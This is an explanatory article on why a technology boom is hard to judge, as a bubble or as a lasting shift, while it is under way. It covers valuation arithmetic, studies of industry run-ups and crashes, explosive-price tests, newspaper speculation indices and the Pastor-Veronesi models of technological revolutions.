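# Why it is hard to tell a technology hype cycle from a real technological shift while it is unfolding

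## What do hype, bubble and technological shift mean, and why are they separate questions?

A hype cycle is a rise and fall in expectations about a technology. The consultancy Gartner also publishes a curve under that name. A technological shift is a lasting, widespread change in how people live or produce things, made possible by a new technology. Electric power and the car each brought one. While they are under way, hype cycles and technological shifts look much the same. Investors put in money quickly, newspapers print big predictions, new companies appear and share prices rise. Economists have mostly studied the prices, historians the inventions and sociologists the promises, and they often use the same words for different things.

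Such a boom can be both a bubble and a real technological shift, though people watching one tend to ask which it is. In August 2025 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, told reporters that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI and that AI was the most important thing to happen in a very long time (Fortune, 2025). These two claims are consistent, although his remark is weak evidence for either because OpenAI depends on investors' money.

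### Hype and technological change

Hype means public claims about a technology that go beyond the evidence for them. A hyped claim may still come true. A promise in 1995 that ordinary people would soon do much of their shopping by computer was hype, because little evidence supported it, but it turned out to be largely right. Some scholars define hype more broadly. An essay for 4S, the Society for Social Studies of Science, includes promotion, collective frenzy and strong emotion as well as exaggerated claims. The narrower definition is easier to apply during a boom, since it only requires comparing a claim with the evidence available at the time.

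Hype is also a poor guide to a technology's importance. In the 1980s, journalists and policymakers focused on industrial robots. They gave far less attention to programmable logic controllers, the devices that run factory machinery, which arguably did more to automate production.

Economists call the technologies with the widest effects general purpose technologies. In *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992) gave them three properties. Many industries use them, they have room to keep improving, and their improvement makes research in those industries more productive. For example, a better electric motor saves a factory some power, but it also gives engineers a reason to invent machines and factory layouts that made no sense without it. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg suggested steam engines, electric motors and semiconductors as likely cases. None of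 these changed an economy immediately, because that takes diffusion, the spread of a technology from its first users to most of those who could use it.

If a technology changes production widely, the change should eventually appear in productivity figures. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics defines the two main measures in its *Office of Productivity and Technology* handbook. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity growth is the part of output growth that more labour or more capital does not explain. Suppose output per hour and equipment per hour both rise by 3 per cent in a year, and capital earns a third of all income. The extra equipment then accounts for 1 percentage point of the rise in output per hour. If the workforce's skills have not changed, the other 2 points are total factor productivity growth. Heavy spending on machines during an investment boom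 can therefore raise labour productivity without raising total factor productivity. Total factor productivity also captures better management and economies of scale, so a rise in it does not necessarily come from new technology.

### What a share is worth

Whether buyers are paying too much is a separate question, usually judged by comparing the price with the asset's fundamental value, which is what its future profits are worth today, discounted for time and risk. An investor who requires a return of 10 per cent a year will pay $1 today for $1.10 in a year. A share is a claim on many such future payments, and its fundamental value is the sum of what each is worth today.

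The sum becomes simple if the payments grow at a steady rate. Let D be next year's payout, r the required return and g the growth rate. Then the price P is

P = D/(1 + r) + D(1 + g)/(1 + r)² + D(1 + g)²/(1 + r)³ + … = D/(r − g)

provided that g is smaller than r. Economists call this the Gordon growth model.

Suppose a share will pay $1 next year and investors require a return of 10 per cent. If payouts grow at 5 per cent a year, the share is worth 1/(0.10 − 0.05), or $20. If they grow at 7 per cent, it is worth 1/(0.10 − 0.07), or about $33. Two extra percentage points of expected growth therefore raise the share's value by two thirds. Investors who disagree about growth will also wait a long time to find out who was right, because the payout in the fifth year would be about $1.22 on the lower forecast and $1.31 on the higher, a gap that one good or bad year could hide. On the higher forecast,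 nearly 60 per cent of the share's value comes from payouts more than twenty years away.

Barsky and De Long (1992) stressed in *Why Does the Stock Market Fluctuate?* that the arithmetic works this way because r − g is small. They estimated that, for the American market as a whole, a shift of about one percentage point in expected growth changes the denominator by about a quarter, which moves the price.

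Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, applied the same reasoning in *Economic volatility* (2002) to the share boom that had ended in 2000. Between 1995 and 2000 the price of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose from 15 times yearly earnings to nearly 30. Greenspan assumed that companies paid out 60 per cent of their earnings, so the payout fell from 4 per cent of the price (0.6/15) to 2 per cent (0.6/30). For the higher price to be right, r − g had to shrink by two percentage points. Either earnings would grow two points faster for ever, or investors had come to accept a lower return. Greenspan thought permanent growth on that scale would be extraordinary. But the price depends only on the difference between r and g, so no one could tell from the price alone whether investors expected faster growth or had accepted a lower return.

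The formula has limits, especially for new technology, because many young companies pay no dividends and hardly any grow at a steady rate. In *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?*, Pastor and Veronesi (2004) replaced it with a more elaborate model for technology firms because of the lack of dividends. Valuations in that model are also sensitive to growth in the distant future.

### Boom and bust, and bubble

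A boom and bust is a large rise in prices followed by a large fall, whatever the cause. Anyone with a price chart can identify one afterwards. A bubble is a boom and bust in which buyers paid more than a reasonable estimate of future profits could justify. Identifying a bubble therefore requires knowing what buyers had reason to believe at the time, which a price chart doesn't show.

In *Bubbles and Crashes*, Goldfarb and Kirsch distinguish reasonable bets that fail from foolish buying. Their example is the Radio Corporation of America, the leading radio company of the 1920s, whose shares cost $43 in January 1926, $568 at their peak in September 1929 and $15 in 1932. Some who bought at the peak may have been foolish and others may have made a sensible forecast that failed, but the price chart looks the same either way. Goldfarb and Kirsch therefore look for evidence about the buyers. They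 call an episode a bubble if it drew in more investors who lacked the tools or experience to judge a price, or if there is compelling evidence that buyers relied on particularly foolish arguments. The distinction matters for policy because foolish buying might call for a rule to prevent it, whereas reasonable bets that fail are part of how a market economy funds experiments.

Some financial economists hold that prices always reflect investors' reasoned beliefs, and so bubbles do not exist. In his Nobel lecture, *Speculative Asset Prices*, Shiller (2014) conceded that the word has no widely accepted definition and offered one based on contagion. News of rising prices excites investors, the excitement spreads from person to person along with stories that seem to justify it, and more people buy despite their doubts. Under this definition, investors need not be mad and the bubble need not end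 in a sudden burst. It is therefore possible in principle to spot a bubble early, but the definition does not establish how far the price has strayed from fundamental value. Pastor and Veronesi accept that technology shares in the late 1990s were a bubble in the loose sense of a long rise and sharp fall, but they dispute the stricter claim that prices exceeded fundamental value.

Under the strict definition, nobody can confirm a bubble before prices fall. During the boom, people can still argue about whether buyers are paying more than a reasonable estimate of value would support.

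### Four combinations

Neither the presence of a bubble nor its absence settles whether a technology will last. History has examples of all four combinations.

| | Lasting shift | No lasting shift |
|---|---|---|
| Bubble | Radio in the 1920s | Beanie Babies in the 1990s |
| No bubble | The telephone in the 1880s | Concorde, 1976–2003 |

Radio became a fixture of daily life, but RCA's share price, even allowing for dividends, did not return to its 1929 level until the 1960s, by which time the company earned most of its money from television. Beanie Babies, plush toys that sold for as much as $5,000 each for a time in 1998 and mostly fetch about $10 today, did not change how people live. They are hardly a technology, but Goldfarb and Kirsch think that bubbles in toys and in inventions have the same causes. The telephone is the least clear case, because Bell's shares lost half their price in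 1883 and 1884 before partly recovering, and doubts about its patents may explain the swing. The British and French governments funded Concorde, the supersonic airliner, so there was no share boom to collapse, and passenger aviation remained subsonic.

### Value created and value captured

A technology that works may not come into wide use, and wide use may not bring its investors a profit. Concorde did what its engineers promised, but few people flew on it. Radio worked and nearly everyone came to own a set, yet anyone who bought RCA shares at the peak and sold in 1932 lost 97 per cent of their money.

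Competition explains much of the gap between use and profit because it affects who keeps the value a technology creates, even when the amount of value is the same. If a machine saves a bakery $100 a year and one company holds a strong patent on it, that company can charge close to $100 a year and keep most of the gain. If ten companies sell equally good machines, each has a reason to undercut the others until the price is near the cost of making one, and the bakery keeps most of the saving. If the bakeries also compete with each other, they pass the saving on to people who buy bread.

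The economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in the United States had kept about 2.2 per cent of the total gain from their innovations since the Second World War, according to *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a National Bureau of Economic Research digest of his work. He then applied this estimate to the computer, software and telecommunications firms of the late 1990s, supposing that productivity growth in those industries had jumped from 5 to 15 per cent a year. If the firms could keep 90 per cent of the resulting gain, their market value should have risen by about $6 trillion, close to the actual rise between 1995 and 2000. With the usual postwar share, it should have risen by $400 billion.

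So investors could have been right about the technology and still overestimated the profits by a factor of fifteen. Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, blamed the bubble in these shares on the error named in the title. An alchemist who learns to turn lead into gold makes this error if he values his future output at today's gold price, because the price will fall once everyone can make gold. The calculation is an illustration, and 2.2 per cent is an average over very different industries. Drug companies with strong patents can keep far more. An investor who expects a high share should be able to name what will keep imitators out.

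Overbuilding can have the same result. Greenspan recalled that in the late 1990s demand for many high-tech products was doubling or tripling every year, but supply in many cases grew even faster, and returns collapsed. Counting users would not have revealed the problem. Railway investors in the 1840s had a similar experience, and *Technology Bubbles* (Krugman, 2025) describes them as right about the technology but wrong about the returns.

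EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) distinguishes two ways an AI boom can end badly. In "dashed expectations", the technology does too little for the wider economy, at least for some years. In a "profitability bust", the gains are real, but too little of them becomes company profit to cover what investors spent. Shareholders may suffer equally in both, but the outcomes are very different for everyone else because users keep benefiting in a profitability bust.

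### Judging while it is unfolding

Judging a boom while it is unfolding means using only the information available at the time. This rule is easy to break, because anyone who knows how a boom ended will see signs of that ending throughout it. Barsky and De Long compared American share prices from 1880 to 1991 with what the shares would have been worth to someone who knew every later dividend in advance. The market stood at more than twice that value at times and less than half at others, which gives a measure of how much hindsight adds. No investor knew future dividends, and Barsky and De Long found that even a century of data, more than earlier investors had, was not enough to estimate the long-run growth of dividends precisely.

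A bad outcome therefore does not prove bad judgement, because well-informed beliefs can turn out to be wrong and, as Goldfarb and Kirsch note, crazy ones can turn out to be right. Greenspan said that the Federal Reserve had suspected a bubble during the 1990s but found it "very difficult to definitively identify a bubble until after the fact". He also gave a reason to expect the difficulty to persist. If a central bank had a reliable warning sign, private investors would have it too, and their selling would stop most bubbles from forming. The argument is good but incomplete, because some investors knowingly overpay in the expectation of selling at a higher price, and a warning sign would not necessarily deter them.

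Two questions need separate answers, each based on the evidence available at the time. The first is whether buyers are paying more for a technology's companies than a reasonable estimate of future profits could justify. The second is whether the technology is lastingly and widely changing how people produce things or how they live.

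## Can share prices show that a boom is a bubble before it breaks?

Eugene Fama, who shared the 2013 Nobel prize in economics with Shiller, has long argued that share prices can't show that a boom is a bubble before it breaks. In his Nobel lecture he defined a bubble as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline", and argued that nobody had shown that such declines can be predicted. In 2013 he challenged other economists to predict the next bubble, according to Briefly's *Are we in an AI bubble?*.

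Fama wants a rule that works systematically, because single warnings prove little. *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2017) gives an example that supports his view. Shiller warned in December 1996 that American share prices were high. Prices then doubled, and even at their low in 2003 they were higher than when he gave the warning.

Unlike the strict definition of a bubble, Fama's requires a predictable decline. Most tests look for that decline because it is easier to measure than overpayment. A test that predicts crashes well would meet Fama's challenge without proving that buyers had overpaid.

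### What happens after an industry's shares double

Greenwood, Shleifer and You tested whether share prices can reveal a bubble before it breaks, using American share returns from January 1926 to March 2014. They sorted companies into 48 industries and looked for run-ups, in which an industry's shares returned at least 100 per cent over two years and beat the overall market by at least 100 percentage points. The shares also had to return at least 50 per cent over five years, which excludes industries that were only recovering from a slump. A crash was a fall of at least 40 per cent at some point in the two years after the industry first met these conditions. Because of this time limit, a bubble call made in 1996 would not count as correct just because prices fell in 2000.

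Greenwood and colleagues found 40 run-ups in industry share prices, of which 21 (53 per cent) ended in a crash. The chance of a crash rose steeply with the size of the run-up, from 20 per cent among industries that had beaten the market by 50 percentage points to 80 per cent among those that had beaten it by 150. They found that this increase in risk was larger than the past volatility of the shares would explain.

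Even so, selling after a run-up brought no gain on average. The 40 industries returned 7 per cent over the next year and nothing over two years. Neither return differed from the market's by more than sampling error could explain. The 21 that crashed lost an average of 42 per cent over the two years, so the other 19 must have gained about 46 per cent on average. Fama was right about average returns, but the risk of a crash had clearly risen.

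Health-care shares more than doubled between April 1976 and April 1978, then rose by an average of more than 65 per cent a year for three more years, with no significant fall until 1981. Anyone who took the first doubling as proof of a bubble and stayed out missed the chance to more than quadruple their money in those three years.

Investors who correctly expected a crash could still lose money by betting on it too early. In the 21 run-ups that crashed, prices rose another 30 per cent on average after the industry first met the definition of a run-up, and peaked an average of six months after that point. Precious-metal shares in the late 1970s rose another 107 per cent. A short seller of those shares, who sells borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less, would have lost more than the original sale brought in before the crash came.

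Some of the 21 crashes may not have been bubbles. Coal shares, which are included in that count, rose with commodity prices in 2006 and 2007 and collapsed in 2008. Their rise may have reflected a sensible forecast that the financial crisis then proved wrong. The 19 run-ups that did not end in a crash were not all successes either. Airline shares fell slightly in the two years after their run-up ended in 1980, but not by enough to count as a crash.

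### What the run-ups that crashed had in common

Fama's argument relied only on past prices, but investors have other information too. Greenwood and colleagues therefore compared the 21 run-ups that crashed with the 19 that did not. Before a crash, volatility (the size of swings in returns) had usually increased, and companies had issued more new shares. Newer firms had gained more than older ones, the whole market had become more expensive relative to earnings, and the rise in prices had accelerated.

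In the American data, neither turnover (the rate at which shares change hands) nor sales growth distinguished the run-ups that ended in a crash from those that did not. Turnover was high in both. An industry can crash even while its sales are growing every year, as Greenspan's recollection of the late 1990s suggests, and fast sales growth is usually what supporters of a boom point to first.

Share issuance is the most interesting of the useful signs because the people who decide on it know the company. Managers have a reason to sell new shares when they think the price is too high. But they also issue shares to pay for good projects, and a real technological shift produces plenty of those. In this sample, a crash was more likely when issuance was higher, but the amount of issuance does not show which motive the managers had.

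The 40 run-ups are a small sample, and they are not all independent. Four of them, including those in software and computer hardware, were part of the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, and four more were part of the boom of 1929. Greenwood and colleagues also tried about eleven measures. If eleven useless and unrelated measures each have a 5 per cent chance of looking useful by luck, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.95¹¹, or 43 per cent. After they adjusted for this, at least five measures still predicted returns. They also studied industries in other countries from 1985 to 2014, and again found that run-ups raised the chance of a crash without lowering average returns, and that high volatility and share issuance helped to predict which run-ups would crash.

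This research therefore only partly answers Fama. Someone using it in 1999 could have said that technology shares were more likely than not to crash within two years, but not in which month. They would also have made much the same prediction about some industries that never crashed.

### Two centuries of booms

In a 2026 working paper, William Goetzmann, Otto Manninen and James Tyler studied American shares from 1792 to 2024. They defined a bubble as a large boom followed by a crash that reversed the earlier gains, and found bubbles to be extremely rare. Their abstract appears in *How frequent are price bubbles?*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution.

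The rarity is partly due to the definition. Both definitions count kinds of boom and bust, but this one requires the fall to reverse the boom. If a share doubles from $100 to $200, a 40 per cent fall takes it to $120. *Bubbles for Fama* would count that as a crash, but people who bought at $100 would still be 20 per cent ahead. To meet the stricter definition, the price would have to fall by half, back to $100.

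Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler also extended the industry study to 2024 and ran it on data from 1871 to 1938, most of which predates the original sample. They report that they replicated the earlier findings, which is a valuable check because nobody designed the 100 per cent and 40 per cent thresholds to fit nineteenth-century shares. But they interpret the results differently. In their view, booms predict volatility, and with it a greater chance of both large gains and large losses, but do not reliably predict crashes.

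Greenwood and colleagues found that after a very large rise in share prices, a further 40 per cent gain became less likely and a crash more likely, which looks like overpricing. Goetzmann and his co-authors conclude that both became more likely. If they are right, a boom is better described as a period of unusual uncertainty, in which a fair price could move a long way in either direction. New technology would produce such uncertainty whether or not anyone had overpaid.

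### Booms and busts in single companies

Single companies provide far more cases than industries do. Robin Greenwood and Christian Stolborg studied 5,306 booms and busts in American shares over 43 years. They counted cases in which the share price had doubled in a year and was still rising, the company was worth more than five times its yearly sales or its book value (its assets minus its debts), and the price then fell by at least half within 24 months (Powell, 2026, *Fewer bubble warnings mean greater danger*).

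Professional analysts did not predict the falls. At the peak they forecast an average return of 52 per cent over the next year, compared with 35 per cent for shares in general, and only 7 per cent of them forecast a loss. They disagreed a good deal, but mostly about how well the company would do. Fewer than one press article in ten used words such as "bubble" or "overvalued", and that proportion did not increase once prices began to fall. Three months before the peak, short sellers had borrowed and sold about 5 per cent of the shares, less than the market average, partly because the shares were expensive to borrow.

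Klement on Investing's *If people talk about a bubble, it's unlikely to crash soon* contrasts the video-game retailer GameStop in 2021 with the internet company Yahoo in 1999. Journalists called GameStop a bubble while its price was soaring, but talk of a bubble in Yahoo was about twice as common in 1997 and 1998 as when the bubble burst. People who had been wrong for two years may have stopped calling it a bubble.

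Greenwood and Stolborg chose the 5,306 shares because they had crashed, so the sample can show what people believed before a crash but not how often the same beliefs came before a lasting success. To find that out, they compared run-ups that ended in a crash with those that didn't. When analysts' forecasts of long-term growth were higher by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation, the chance of a crash rose from 67 to 75 per cent. High fees for borrowing shares also predicted crashes, but the number of shares sold short did not.

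Powell's conclusion that fewer warnings mean greater danger goes beyond the evidence. The comparison tested analysts' optimism, not silence in the press, and the share of run-ups that ended in a crash rose only modestly, from 67 to 75 per cent. It is more striking that 67 per cent ended in a fall of at least half even when forecasts were ordinary. That is higher than the figure for industries, despite the stricter requirement for a crash, because a single company can fail while its competitors prosper. A fall of half after a doubling also only returns the price to where it stood a year earlier.

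### A test for explosive prices

Peter Phillips, Shu-Ping Shi and Jun Yu took a more mathematical approach, which they set out in working papers on "multiple bubbles" in 2013. Their test looks for prices that rise faster the higher they get. Analysts usually apply it to the price divided by dividends, so that ordinary growth in payouts does not set it off. Call that ratio y, and let Δyₜ be its change between month t − 1 and month t. The test uses the equation

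Δyₜ = α + βyₜ₋₁ + φ₁Δyₜ₋₁ + … + φₖΔyₜ₋ₖ + εₜ

Here α is a constant, the φ terms allow for short-lived momentum, and εₜ is the part of the change that nobody could have predicted from the past. The test is whether β is above zero. If β is zero, the level of the ratio does not affect its next change, and the ratio follows a random walk. If β is above zero, the ratio is explosive. With a β of 0.03 and no other influences, a ratio of 20 would rise by 0.6 in the next month and a ratio of 40 would rise by 1.2.

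The procedure for any given month is as follows.

1. Take a stretch of data that ends in that month, estimate β from it, and divide the estimate by its standard error, which measures how uncertain it is. A large positive result is evidence of explosive growth.
2. Do the same for every earlier starting date that leaves enough data, and keep the largest result.
3. Simulate many random walks on a computer, put them through the same steps, and find the level that only 5 per cent of them exceed.
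4. If the result from the real data is above that level, mark the month as explosive. Then move on to the next month.

The episode begins in the first month above the level and ends in the first month back below it. The start dates vary because a long record may contain an earlier boom and bust. The ratio then appears to return to its average over the whole record, which can hide a new explosion at the end.

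The test uses only data available at the time, which is an advantage over studies that start from known crashes. Atsiwo (2025), in *A three-step machine learning approach to predict market bubbles with financial news*, calls this type of test a widely recognised way to detect bubbles in real time. He uses one to mark the bubble periods in the S&P 500, then tries to predict them from news and economic data.

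But an explosive price is not necessarily too high. In the Gordon growth model, the ratio of price to next year's dividend is 1/(r − g), where r is the return investors require and g is the expected growth rate of dividends. Suppose good news about a technology steadily raises expected growth, and r − g shrinks from 5 per cent to 4, then 3, then 2. The ratio goes from 20 to 25, then 33, then 50. Each rise is larger than the one before, so the path looks explosive, although every price is correct given what investors believe. The test cannot show whether those beliefs are reasonable. Some economists also have models in which well-informed investors produce a boom and a crash.

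The test also needs several months of acceleration before it can detect anything, by which time prices are already high, and it does not show when the boom will end. An accelerating fall can fit the equation as well as an accelerating rise, so someone still has to check the chart to see which occurred. The 5 per cent threshold also allows some false alarms by design. If share prices followed a pure random walk for fifty years, the test would still mark about 30 of the 600 months as explosive.

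### Counting warnings in newspapers

Prices record what people paid, and newspapers may record some of what they were thinking. Quinn, Turner and Walker (2025), in *Speculation in the UK, 1785-2019*, built a monthly index from 1.2 million articles in the business section of The Times. They searched for five terms: "bubble", "mania", and words that begin with "speculat", "gambl" or "overtrad", the last being an old term for speculation. An article scores one point for each of the five that it contains. The index is then

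10,000 × (total points for the month) / (total words in the business section that month)

so 40 articles with one term each, in a section of 200,000 words, would give a reading of 2. Quinn and his co-authors checked headlines to make sure that the articles were about financial speculation and not, for example, about who might be the next chairman of a company.

The index was low until about 1825, very high until about 1890, low again until about 1967, and then rose until 2007. Quinn and colleagues link these long periods to how easily people could trade shares and commodities, how much finance was available, what society thought of speculators and how much the government was borrowing. Anyone using the index to warn of bubbles would have to allow for these conditions, because if the threshold were fixed low enough to catch a boom in the 1950s, the index would have exceeded it for most of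 Queen Victoria's reign.

Speculation also doesn't necessarily mean overpricing. The study defines it as trading only to profit from price changes, which can push prices towards or away from fundamental value. The index also misses the canal mania. Parliament authorised 51 canal companies with tradeable shares between 1790 and 1794, but hardly anyone traded them, so there was little speculation to report. The clearest results are about slow changes. Lower interest rates led to a measurable rise in speculation only after 33 months, and banking crises became more likely after several years of high speculation.

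Marco Grotteria of London Business School and Afonso Monteiro and Constantine Yannelis of the University of Cambridge used a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to read about 796,000 articles from The Economist. *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that about 468,000 of them discussed financial markets in some depth. The language model scored these for signs of a bubble, such as the intensity of speculative stories, and the economists put the scores into three statistical models that weight them differently. They compared the results with 22 past bubbles in ten countries, from the railway mania of the 1840s to the housing boom before 2008, according to Techkoll's *Studie uppskattar risken för AI-bubbla till 97 procent* (2026).

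Financial journalists constantly warn of disaster. On average, the articles implied a 20 per cent chance of a major market collapse within six months. The actual frequency was 5.7 per cent, as the Chinese financial site CFi.CN (中财网) reports in *AI股票9月泡沫概率高达97% 研报警示类似互联网泡沫* (2026). The implied chance never fell below 12 per cent in 170 years, and every month contained some warning of a bubble, according to the Financial Times article that Roush (2026) quotes in *Business journalists and bubbles*. A warning in the press therefore means little by itself. Grotteria and his co-authors argue that the useful sign is a rise well above the usual level.

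The index's usefulness is harder to judge. CFi.CN reports that it gave an accurate signal in 74 per cent of bubble periods, while Techkoll gives 74 per cent as a share of comparisons. If each comparison is between a bubble period and a calm one, guessing would be right half the time, so 74 per cent is less impressive than it sounds. The index also cut the error in forecasts of the Nasdaq's return over the next year by 11 per cent, which is helpful but leaves most of the error. Any study of this kind must also keep hindsight out of its language model's output, because a model trained on recent text may draw on accounts of what happened after 1999.

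For September 2026, one of the three models gave a 97 per cent probability that AI shares were in a bubble, compared with an index reading of 94 per cent before the dot-com crash. The other two gave about 40 per cent, still well above the historical average. All three models draw on the same scores, so the gap must come from how they use those scores. The Economist articles run only to 2013, so the 2026 reading depends on how well the index works on material from outside that archive.

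Grotteria and Othen (2026) announced the result in an article for London Business School, *New research suggests AI bubble bursting and to expect major market collapse*. The headline overstates the result. The index measures how closely financial commentary resembles the commentary during 22 earlier episodes. None of the estimates is the probability of an imminent crash, as The Intellectualist (2026) points out in *AI Bubble Odds as High as 97%, Study Finds*. AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026, but that does not prove that buyers had overpaid.

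Journalists warned constantly in the Economist study but hardly at all in the work on single companies. These findings may both be right, because a writer who surveys the whole market every week has regular occasion to worry about it, whereas a reporter who covers Yahoo mostly writes about Yahoo's latest results.

### How much a warning is worth

A test can catch most crashes and still be wrong most times it gives a warning. Suppose 10 per cent of booms end in a crash, and a test gives a warning in 80 per cent of those booms and in 20 per cent of the rest. Out of 1,000 booms, the test would correctly warn of 80 of the 100 crashes and give false alarms in 180 of the other 900 booms. Of its 260 warnings, 80 would be correct, so a warning would mean about a 31 per cent chance of a crash.

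In general, if p is the base rate of crashes, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the chance of a crash after a warning is

dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

The base rate makes a large difference. The table applies the same imaginary test, with 80 per cent detection and 20 per cent false alarms, to the example and to two of the real crash rates above.

| Where someone applies the test | Crash rate without a warning system | Chance of a crash after a warning |
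|---|---|---|
| Any six-month period, for a major market collapse | 5.7% | 19% |
| The example | 10% | 31% |
| A US industry after a run-up, over two years | 53% | 82% |

A test is therefore much more informative after prices have doubled than in an ordinary month. A lower false alarm rate also makes it more informative. If the rate in the example fell from 20 to 5 per cent, a warning would mean a 64 per cent chance of a crash. But the few dozen run-ups on record are too few to distinguish a 5 per cent rate from a 20 per cent rate with much confidence.

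A warning that is usually wrong can still be useful. In the example, the chance of a crash is 31 per cent after a warning and less than 3 per cent without one, so a bank might reasonably hold more capital after a warning. A short seller who acted on the same warning would lose money about two times in three, and could lose even when the warning was right if prices first rose another 30 per cent.

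## Could well-informed investors produce the same boom and crash?

In theory, well-informed investors could produce the same boom and crash. Uncertainty about a new technology can justify a very high share price, which may collapse once investors know more. In one well-known model, shares crash because the technology is succeeding. The dot-com crash fits the uncertainty explanation better than it fits this model.

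### Why uncertainty raises prices

In the earlier example of the Gordon growth formula, a share that will pay $1 next year is worth about $33 if investors require a return of 10 per cent and are certain that payouts will grow at 7 per cent a year. If growth is instead equally likely to be 5 or 9 per cent, its average is still 7 per cent, but the share is worth $20 in one case and $100 in the other. The average of those values is $60, so uncertainty about growth has raised the price by 80 per cent.

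This happens because fast growth adds more value than slow growth takes away. The payout in the fiftieth year would be about $28 at 7 per cent growth, but the average of the payouts at 5 per cent ($11) and 9 per cent ($68) is $40. The function 1/(r − g) is convex in g, so its average over several growth rates is higher than its value at the average rate.

The price can then fall steeply even if expected growth stays the same. If investors learn that growth will be 7 per cent, the share drops from $60 to $33, a fall of 44 per cent, which counts as a crash under the 40 per cent rule in *Bubbles for Fama*. Small changes in the odds can also move the price. In an example from Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025), growth is equally likely to be 1 or 9 per cent, and the share is worth $55.56. If the chance of slow growth rises to 60 per cent, the value falls to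 $46.67.

Pastor and Veronesi used this reasoning to ask whether the Nasdaq, the exchange where many American technology shares trade, was too expensive at its peak on 10 March 2000, when its companies were worth 8.55 times their book value. They assumed that these companies would earn 3 percentage points a year more on their book value than other companies did, until competition removed the advantage after an average of 20 years. They also assumed that investors required 3 percentage points a year more from shares in general than from safe bonds. Under these assumptions, the ratio would have been 4.87 if investors had been certain about the extra profits. It would have reached 8.55 if their uncertainty about average profitability had a standard deviation of 3.38 percentage points.

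Enough uncertainty can justify almost any price, so the estimate of uncertainty needs a check. Pastor and Veronesi checked it against volatility, because prices swing more when investors are less sure. Their estimate implied a volatility of 47 per cent a year. Actual volatility was 41 per cent in March 2000 and averaged 47 per cent over the year, whereas the model without uncertainty gave only 25 per cent. The match gives the model some support, but excitable buyers who kept changing their minds would also have made prices swing.

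The answer also depends heavily on events far in the future. If competition arrived after 15 years instead of 20, the extra profitability had to be about 5 percentage points instead of 3. In a simpler example from the same paper, investors require a return of 20 per cent and a share costs 50 times next year's dividend. If they knew the dividend's growth rate, it would have to be 18 per cent to justify that price. If they thought the rate equally likely to lie anywhere in a range with a standard deviation of 4 points, an average of 13.06 per cent would be enough. But that range extends to 19.99 per cent, just below the rate at which the formula gives an infinite price, and the most optimistic tenth of it accounts for two thirds of the share's value. No evidence available in 2000 could have shown whether it was reasonable to assume this small chance of extreme growth. The full model avoids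 infinite prices because competition eventually ends the high profits.

Some prices were too high for even the full model to explain plausibly. In 1999 Amazon lost $1.26 for every dollar of its book value, and the travel company Priceline lost $2.64. Under assumptions that worked for Yahoo and Cisco, the uncertainty needed to justify Amazon's and Priceline's prices implied volatilities of 147 and 192 per cent, which Pastor and Veronesi considered implausible. Amazon and Priceline both later became very profitable.

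### How success could bring prices down

Pástor and Veronesi (2007), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, added a second reason for a crash. Their model works as follows.

1. A new technology appears, and nobody knows how much it would raise productivity. The best guess is zero, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points a year. Switching the whole economy to it would add risk for no expected gain, so a few small companies try it first.
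2. Investors watch those companies' profits and revise their estimate of the technology's productivity. Good results raise both the estimate and the companies' share prices.
3. If the estimate rises far enough, the whole economy switches and cannot switch back. In the main example the estimate has to reach about 4 percentage points a year, because the switch is costly and exposes everyone to the risk that the estimate is wrong.
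4. As the switch becomes more likely, the risk becomes harder to avoid. While the technology is small, investors can diversify, which means holding many other assets so that its failure would hardly affect them. Once the whole economy depends on it, a disappointment would reduce the value of almost everything they own.
5. Investors therefore require a higher return, which makes future profits worth less today. Eventually this outweighs the good news about productivity, and prices fall.

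The steady-growth formula roughly illustrates this. With a payout of $1 and a required return of 10 per cent, the price rises from $20 to $25 if good news raises expected growth from 5 to 6 per cent. Suppose more good news then raises expected growth to 6.5 per cent, but also makes the switch so likely that investors require a return of 12 per cent. The price falls to 1/(0.12 − 0.065), or about $18, even though expected growth has risen.

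In the simplest version of the model, the economy decides whether to switch on a fixed date. Suppose the estimate on that date could be either just above or just below the level needed. Expected profits are almost the same in both cases, but the price if the economy switches, divided by the price if it does not, is

e^(−γA²σ²)

Here γ measures how much investors dislike risk, σ is their remaining uncertainty about the technology, and A is a little less than the number of years the model has left to run. In the main example γ is 4, A is about 18 and σ is about 0.035, so the ratio is about 0.2. The decision to switch therefore makes the new companies' shares worth about 80 per cent less than they would otherwise be.

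Pástor and Veronesi simulated 50,000 possible histories, and the economy switched to the new technology in only about 2 per cent of them. In those histories, the new companies' price relative to book value rose and then fell, on average. In the rest, it drifted down slightly. Investors never expected prices to fall, and across all the histories they earned the returns they expected. The bubble pattern appears only after someone picks out the histories that ended in a technological revolution. This is survivorship bias, the error of judging from successes because people have forgotten the failures.

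Such a crash would not be a bubble under Fama's definition, because nobody could have predicted it. The model also fits the finding by Greenwood, Shleifer and You that industries did not earn unusually low returns, on average, after a run-up. It fits less well with their evidence that signs such as heavy share issuance helped predict which industries would do badly.

### Railroads and the internet

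Pástor and Veronesi compared the model with two American booms. They looked mainly at beta, which measures how much one group of shares tends to move when another moves by 1 per cent. If a technology's risk is spreading to the whole economy, the beta of its shares should rise before the switch, and volatility should rise for all shares.

| | Railroads, 1830–1861 | Internet, 1992–2005 |
|---|---|---|
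| Shares in the new technology | Railroad companies | Nasdaq |
| Shares used for comparison | Other companies on the New York Stock Exchange | New York and American stock exchanges |
| Beta of the new technology's shares | About 0.2 in 1850, 1.8 in 1856 | 1.0 in 1997, 2.0 in mid-2002 |
| Volatility of those shares | 33.5% in 1857 | 11% in 1995, 47% in early 2002 |
| Volatility of the comparison shares | 23.1% in 1857 | 8% in 1995, 21% in late 2002 |
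| Fall in the new technology's shares | 58%, June 1853 to October 1857 | 78%, March 2000 to October 2002 |

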